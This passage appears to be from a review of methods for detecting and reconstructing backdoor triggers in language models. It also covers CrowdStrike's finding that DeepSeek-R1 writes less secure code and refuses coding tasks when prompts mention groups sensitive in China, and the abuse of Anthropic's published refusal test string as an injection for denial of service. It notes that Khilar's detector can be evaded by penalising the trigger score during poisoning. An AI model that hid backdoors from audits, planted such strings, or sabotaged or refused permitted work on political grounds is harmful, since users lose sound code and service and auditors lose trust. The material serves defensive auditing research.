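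$$\bar{\boldsymbol\delta}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(\mathbf{h}^{\text{after}}_{j}(x_i)-\mathbf{h}^{\text{before}}_{j}(x_i)\Big)$$

Here $\mathbf{h}_j(x_i)$ is the activation in the middle layer at token *j* of sample $x_i$, and *N* is 10,000. The researchers then added this average difference to the fine-tuned model's activations as it generated text. One model had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers. With the difference added, it responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist by writing about "cat coffee".

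An agent with this information identified the broad aim of fine-tuning more than twice as well as one that could only chat with the models, and specific details more than 30 times as well. The method needs the original model but not the training data or a guess at the payload. But Minder and colleagues present the result partly as a warning about test models. The trace seems to come from training on examples that all share a subject, and mixing in ordinary pretraining text mostly removed it. Poison planted in pretraining is already mixed with ordinary text, so the method could work in experiments and still miss a real attack.

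Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, compared two ways of using sparse autoencoders to search for differences between the activations of an original model and its fine-tuned version. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to describe each activation as a combination of a few features from a large set. One version learned from the difference between the two models' activations, while the other, called a crosscoder, learned from both sets of activations side by side. The test model had 360 million parameters and wrote vulnerable database code when the prompt gave a particular year.

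Kumar scored how well the best single feature picked out triggered prompts, using

$$\text{score} = \frac{2PR}{P+R}\,(1-F),$$

where *P* is the share of flagged prompts that contained the trigger, *R* is the share of triggered prompts that the feature flagged, and *F* is the share of untriggered prompts that it flagged. The difference-based method scored 0.40 and the crosscoder about 0.01.

The score of 0.40 was the highest the test allowed. Each feature flagged the 5% of prompts on which it was most active, or 125 of 2,500, but 500 prompts contained the trigger. Even a perfect feature could therefore reach only a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.25, which gives 0.40. The best feature's signal was very clean, but Kumar chose it from thousands by using labels that showed which prompts were triggered, which an auditor would not have. The crosscoder's failure may not generalise either. *Cross-Architecture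 Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) reports that a crosscoder found a feature for alignment with the Chinese government in released Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 models.

Both approaches need the original model, which an auditor may not have. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) make a substitute by fine-tuning a clean public model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. The substitute learns the suspect model's normal processing but is never trained on the trigger, so the two models should differ most on triggered prompts and prompts about related subjects.

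In one test, the suspect model quoted a villain from *Harry Potter* when a user seemed obsessed with the books. A group of prompts that only mentioned Harry Potter produced a difference about six standard deviations above the average, so an auditor could come close to the trigger without guessing it. This depends on the trigger having related subjects. The researchers don't expect generic prompts to find a trigger that is a random string, because it has none.

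### Reconstructing the trigger

Other tools try to recover the trigger itself. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that exploits the tendency of poisoned models to memorise their poisoned examples. Feeding a model special markers from its chat template can make it reproduce parts of those examples, including the trigger. The scanner breaks the recovered text into pieces and scores each one by its effect on the model. A real trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and make its output much less varied. Part of the trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor, which makes the search easier.

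The scanner needs the weights, but not the original model, the training data or a guess at the payload. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that, for backdoors with a fixed output, it detected 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. Thirteen is a small sample, and a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still pass all 13 about one time in 18. When the payload was insecure code, which varies from one answer to the next, the scanner recovered a working trigger in most but not all of six models. Its success may also depend on how heavily a model has memorised the poison, and Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak signs of memorisation in a backdoor of their own.

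*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that, in an early test, another scanner flagged all three backdoored models as suspicious, but also flagged all five clean ones.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looks for the trigger without running the suspect model at all. For each token *k* in the vocabulary, the method computes

$$\sigma(k) = \lVert \Delta W\,\mathbf{x}_k \rVert, \qquad z(k) = \frac{\sigma(k)-\mu(k)}{s(k)}.$$

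$\Delta W$ is the difference between the suspect's weights and those of a clean reference model in one early part of the network. $\mathbf{x}_k$ is the activation that token *k* produces there in the original model, so σ(*k*) measures how strongly the change in weights acts on that token. σ(*k*) depends mostly on the original model, and its values for two unrelated clean fine-tuned models had a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore subtracts μ(*k*), the average of σ(*k*) across clean models, and divides by their standard deviation *s*(*k*).

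For all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, the word or word fragment that the method ranked highest was part of the trigger. The method needs the original model and about five clean fine-tuned versions of it, but no poisoned data or guess at the payload. It fails against an attacker who knows the formula. When Khilar added a penalty on the trigger's score to the poisoning objective, the method recovered neither of two triggers, and the backdoors worked as well as before.

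An auditor can also train a poisoned model to propose its own trigger. In *From Poisoned to Aware*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) first fine-tuned poisoned models on the training data with questions and answers reversed, so that a model given a bad answer would produce the prompt that caused it. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model proposed a trigger, the researchers added it to ten requests, and the reward depended mainly on how many of these produced the payload.

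Shen and colleagues measured success as the overlap between the proposed and true triggers, where 1 is an exact match. Across five backdoors, the score was at most 0.008 before reinforcement learning and between 0.54 and 1.00 afterwards. They call this ability "self-awareness", but since every guess gets tested, it may be closer to an efficient search. In a model trained to write vulnerable code when given a trigger, the search also found many phrases that nobody had planted but that had the same effect.

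This method is the most demanding because it reuses the poisoned training set and requires knowledge of what the payload looks like. The table compares it with the others.

| Method | Original model | Training data | Guess at the payload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigating agent (Sheshadri and colleagues) | No | No | No |
| Probes on sleeper agents | No | No | Rough idea |
| Average activation differences (Minder and colleagues) | Yes | No | No |
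| Sparse autoencoder on differences (Kumar) | Yes | No, but labelled triggered prompts | No, given those labels |
| Activation matching (Haselhorst and colleagues) | A clean related model | No | No |
| Microsoft's scanner | No | No | No |
| Weight comparison (Khilar) | Yes, and clean fine-tuned versions | No | No |
| Trained self-report (Shen and colleagues) | No | Yes | Yes |

Artificial insertion probably makes most of these methods look better than they would be in practice. Khilar poisoned 12.5% of the training prompts, Shen and colleagues 10% to 20%, and Kumar 40%, but in the pretraining experiments of Souly and colleagues, poisoning 0.00016% of the data was enough for the attack to work. The models in *AuditBench* are narrowly fine-tuned too, and Sheshadri and colleagues warn that this may make them easier to audit than models whose bad behaviour emerges more diffusely. *Censored LLMs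 as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) uses a more natural test case, Chinese models that avoid politically sensitive subjects, and asks them about 12 topics such as Tibet and Falun Gong.

### Whether detectors also flag intended behaviour

If safety training and poisoning install the same kind of thing, a backdoor detector should also flag beneficial triggers, and perhaps ordinary refusals. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested this properly by running one detector, with a fixed threshold, on harmful backdoors, protective backdoors and ordinary refusals in otherwise matched models. Several studies come close enough to suggest an answer.

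Haselhorst and colleagues ran their method on eight backdoored models, and also on two released Chinese models, Qwen2.5-7B and DeepSeek-7B, to look for political censorship. Such censorship is closer to an intended refusal than to an attack, since a developer in China has legal reasons to want it. On one of their two measures, the backdoored models' triggers scored 7 to 205 standard deviations above ordinary prompts. Politically sensitive questions about China scored 5.0 standard deviations above ordinary prompts in Qwen and 0.85 in DeepSeek. About 1.6 standard deviations marks the top 5%.

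The detector thus picked up a conditional behaviour in Qwen that no attacker is known to have planted, but the signal was weaker than for any backdoor. This might mean that intended refusals are more closely tied to the rest of a model's processing. It might also reflect different models, training methods or amounts of training, and comparing two models isn't enough to separate these explanations. Haselhorst and colleagues say that their comparison can't establish intent. They also expect any two separately instruction-tuned models to differ somewhat on sensitive prompts, because the models' refusals differ. The researchers have no formal way to tell this difference from tampering.

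Work on harmless triggers also suggests that detectors respond to the trigger condition regardless of its purpose. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used sparse autoencoders on models in which a trigger only switches the language, and some features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. The paper adds that features which detect a trigger don't necessarily control the behaviour, so finding a backdoor this way may not be enough to remove it. Khilar's method had to distinguish the trigger from decoy phrases that shared some of its words. The decoys came with normal answers, so this tests whether the method can find a phrase that changes behaviour, but not whether it can tell a good change from a bad one.

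Microsoft warns that its scanner may miss triggers that owners insert as fingerprints. Such a miss would not show that the scanner can recognise a legitimate purpose, because owners may design these triggers to escape detection, and an attacker could copy the design. *Towards Generalized and Stealthy Watermarking for Generative Code Models* (2025), for example, uses two backdoor detectors to measure how well an owner's mark stays hidden.

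Based on this evidence, I expect a detector that finds arbitrary triggers to flag BackdoorAlign's secret prompt as readily as the trigger of a jailbreak backdoor.

 Ordinary refusals should matter mainly to methods that compare two models, and only when the reference model lacks the same safety training.

### Vulnerable code from DeepSeek-R1

An observer of a deployed model can't establish a behavior's purpose by asking researchers what they planted. The best-known case concerns DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American security company CrowdStrike, reports that the model wrote less secure code when the prompt mentioned subjects politically sensitive in China.

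CrowdStrike wrote 50 coding tasks and combined each with 121 versions of a system prompt. The versions added details irrelevant to the task, such as that the code was for a financial institution, and sometimes mentioned a place or group, such as Taiwan or the Uyghurs, which was also irrelevant. The researchers sent every combination five times, for 30,250 requests per model. They ran the released weights directly, so filters in DeepSeek's app could not affect the results. A language model then rated each answer's security from 1 to 5. On 85 answers that a person also rated, it identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

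Without any added description, 19% of R1's answers were vulnerable. The rate rose to 27.2% when the system prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. That is an increase of 8.2 percentage points, or about 43% in relative terms. CrowdStrike's description of such increases as "up to 50%" is also relative. Most answers had no serious vulnerabilities in either case.

Chance could also explain the headline comparison. The model gave 250 answers under each version of the system prompt, so 27.2% would be 68 vulnerable answers, against about 48 in a baseline of the same size. If the added descriptions had no effect and the answers were independent, chance would produce one or two gaps that large among 120 comparisons. The broader pattern is better evidence. CrowdStrike reports statistically significant increases for mentions of Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a religious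 movement banned in China. A smaller model trained on R1's answers often showed stronger effects.

R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always complied. Sometimes R1 wrote in its reasoning that the group was sensitive, planned the code in detail anyway, and then gave a short refusal.

There is only weak evidence that someone trained R1 to sabotage code for these groups. A deliberate backdoor usually has a much larger effect. In *Sleeper Agents*, the trigger increased vulnerabilities up to fivefold, while here the rate rose by less than half. Frequent refusals would also draw attention to the topics a saboteur would want to hide. But a saboteur might prefer a small effect because it is easier to deny, so the effect's size alone can't rule out intent. CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to determine the cause, but considers deliberate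 training in insecure code unlikely.

It suggests a side effect of political training instead. Chinese law requires AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and training R1 to comply may have linked certain groups with negative traits, which then affected its code. This would be a form of emergent misalignment, similar to the fish recipes of Dubiński and colleagues, where a subject in the training data became a trigger for unrelated bad behaviour. A simpler explanation may be that training the model to refuse these topics interferes with its work even when it doesn't refuse. The code in one of CrowdStrike's examples was invalid as well as insecure, which fits general interference better than a learned habit of writing vulnerabilities.

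Because R1's weights are public, researchers can test these explanations. Independent groups have already fine-tuned the model to answer suppressed political questions, according to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026). If the insecure code is a side effect of censorship, it should become less common in those versions. Researchers could also train a clean model to avoid the same topics, using data that contains no code, and check whether the code it writes is less secure when a prompt mentions those topics.

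*Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) supports the political part of the finding. It compared R1 with mostly Western models on 100 questions about sensitive Chinese topics and 100 about American politics. R1's answers differed significantly from the other models' only on the Chinese topics. The study measured political answers, not code security, so it does not replicate the coding result.

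### Anthropic's test string

A trigger can also be implemented outside the model. Anthropic published a string that made its Claude service return a refusal. The company runs classifiers that can stop an answer partway through, and the string let developers test how their software handled an interruption without writing a harmful request. Anthropic's documentation explained the string's purpose and distinguished refusals by these classifiers from refusals that the model writes itself.

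The string had a harmless purpose, but publishing it gave outsiders a way to halt Claude. Frichette explains in *Claude Magic String Denial of Service* that an attacker could put it in a document, support ticket or log file that Claude would later read. If an application kept the string in its conversation history, every later request would also fail until someone removed it. Frichette links to malware that used the technique, and reports that Anthropic had patched the behaviour by May 2026.

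The string belonged to the system that serves the model, so it is not evidence of a backdoor in Claude's weights. But to someone who could only send prompts, it would have looked like a textbook refusal backdoor, with an arbitrary string as the trigger and a refusal as the payload. Disclosing such a string also makes it easier to misuse. BackdoorAlign keeps its protective prompt secret partly for this reason, but a test string is useful only if developers know it.

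### What behaviour, weights and training records can establish

Behavioural tests can establish that a system treats some inputs differently, and by how much, but they can't locate the cause, as the test string shows. The same model can also behave differently depending on who hosts it. In *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models*, the version of R1 hosted by Amazon's cloud service did not show the deviation on Chinese topics. An auditor testing only that version would have missed the deviation. Tests of DeepSeek's app alone could not have determined whether it came from the model's training or the app's filters.

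Access to the weights removes that ambiguity. Since CrowdStrike ran R1 without any outside filter, the refusals about Falun Gong must come from the model. Earlier versions of the weights can also help auditors narrow down when a behaviour appeared, for instance if it is absent before post-training. But auditors can't tell from the weights who wanted the behaviour. A scan that finds nothing is weak evidence that a model is clean, especially if the attacker knew which scan to expect.

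Training records can provide the best evidence of intent. If DeepSeek's data contained vulnerable code paired with mentions of Tibet, a side effect of political training would no longer be the most likely explanation, though investigators would still have to find out who added the examples and why. Deliberate sabotage would become much less plausible if the data contained only political questions and approved answers. Investigators can also use the records to retrain a model without the suspect examples and see whether the behaviour disappears, as Murray and colleagues did when they traced Tülu 3's false corrections to about 250 examples.
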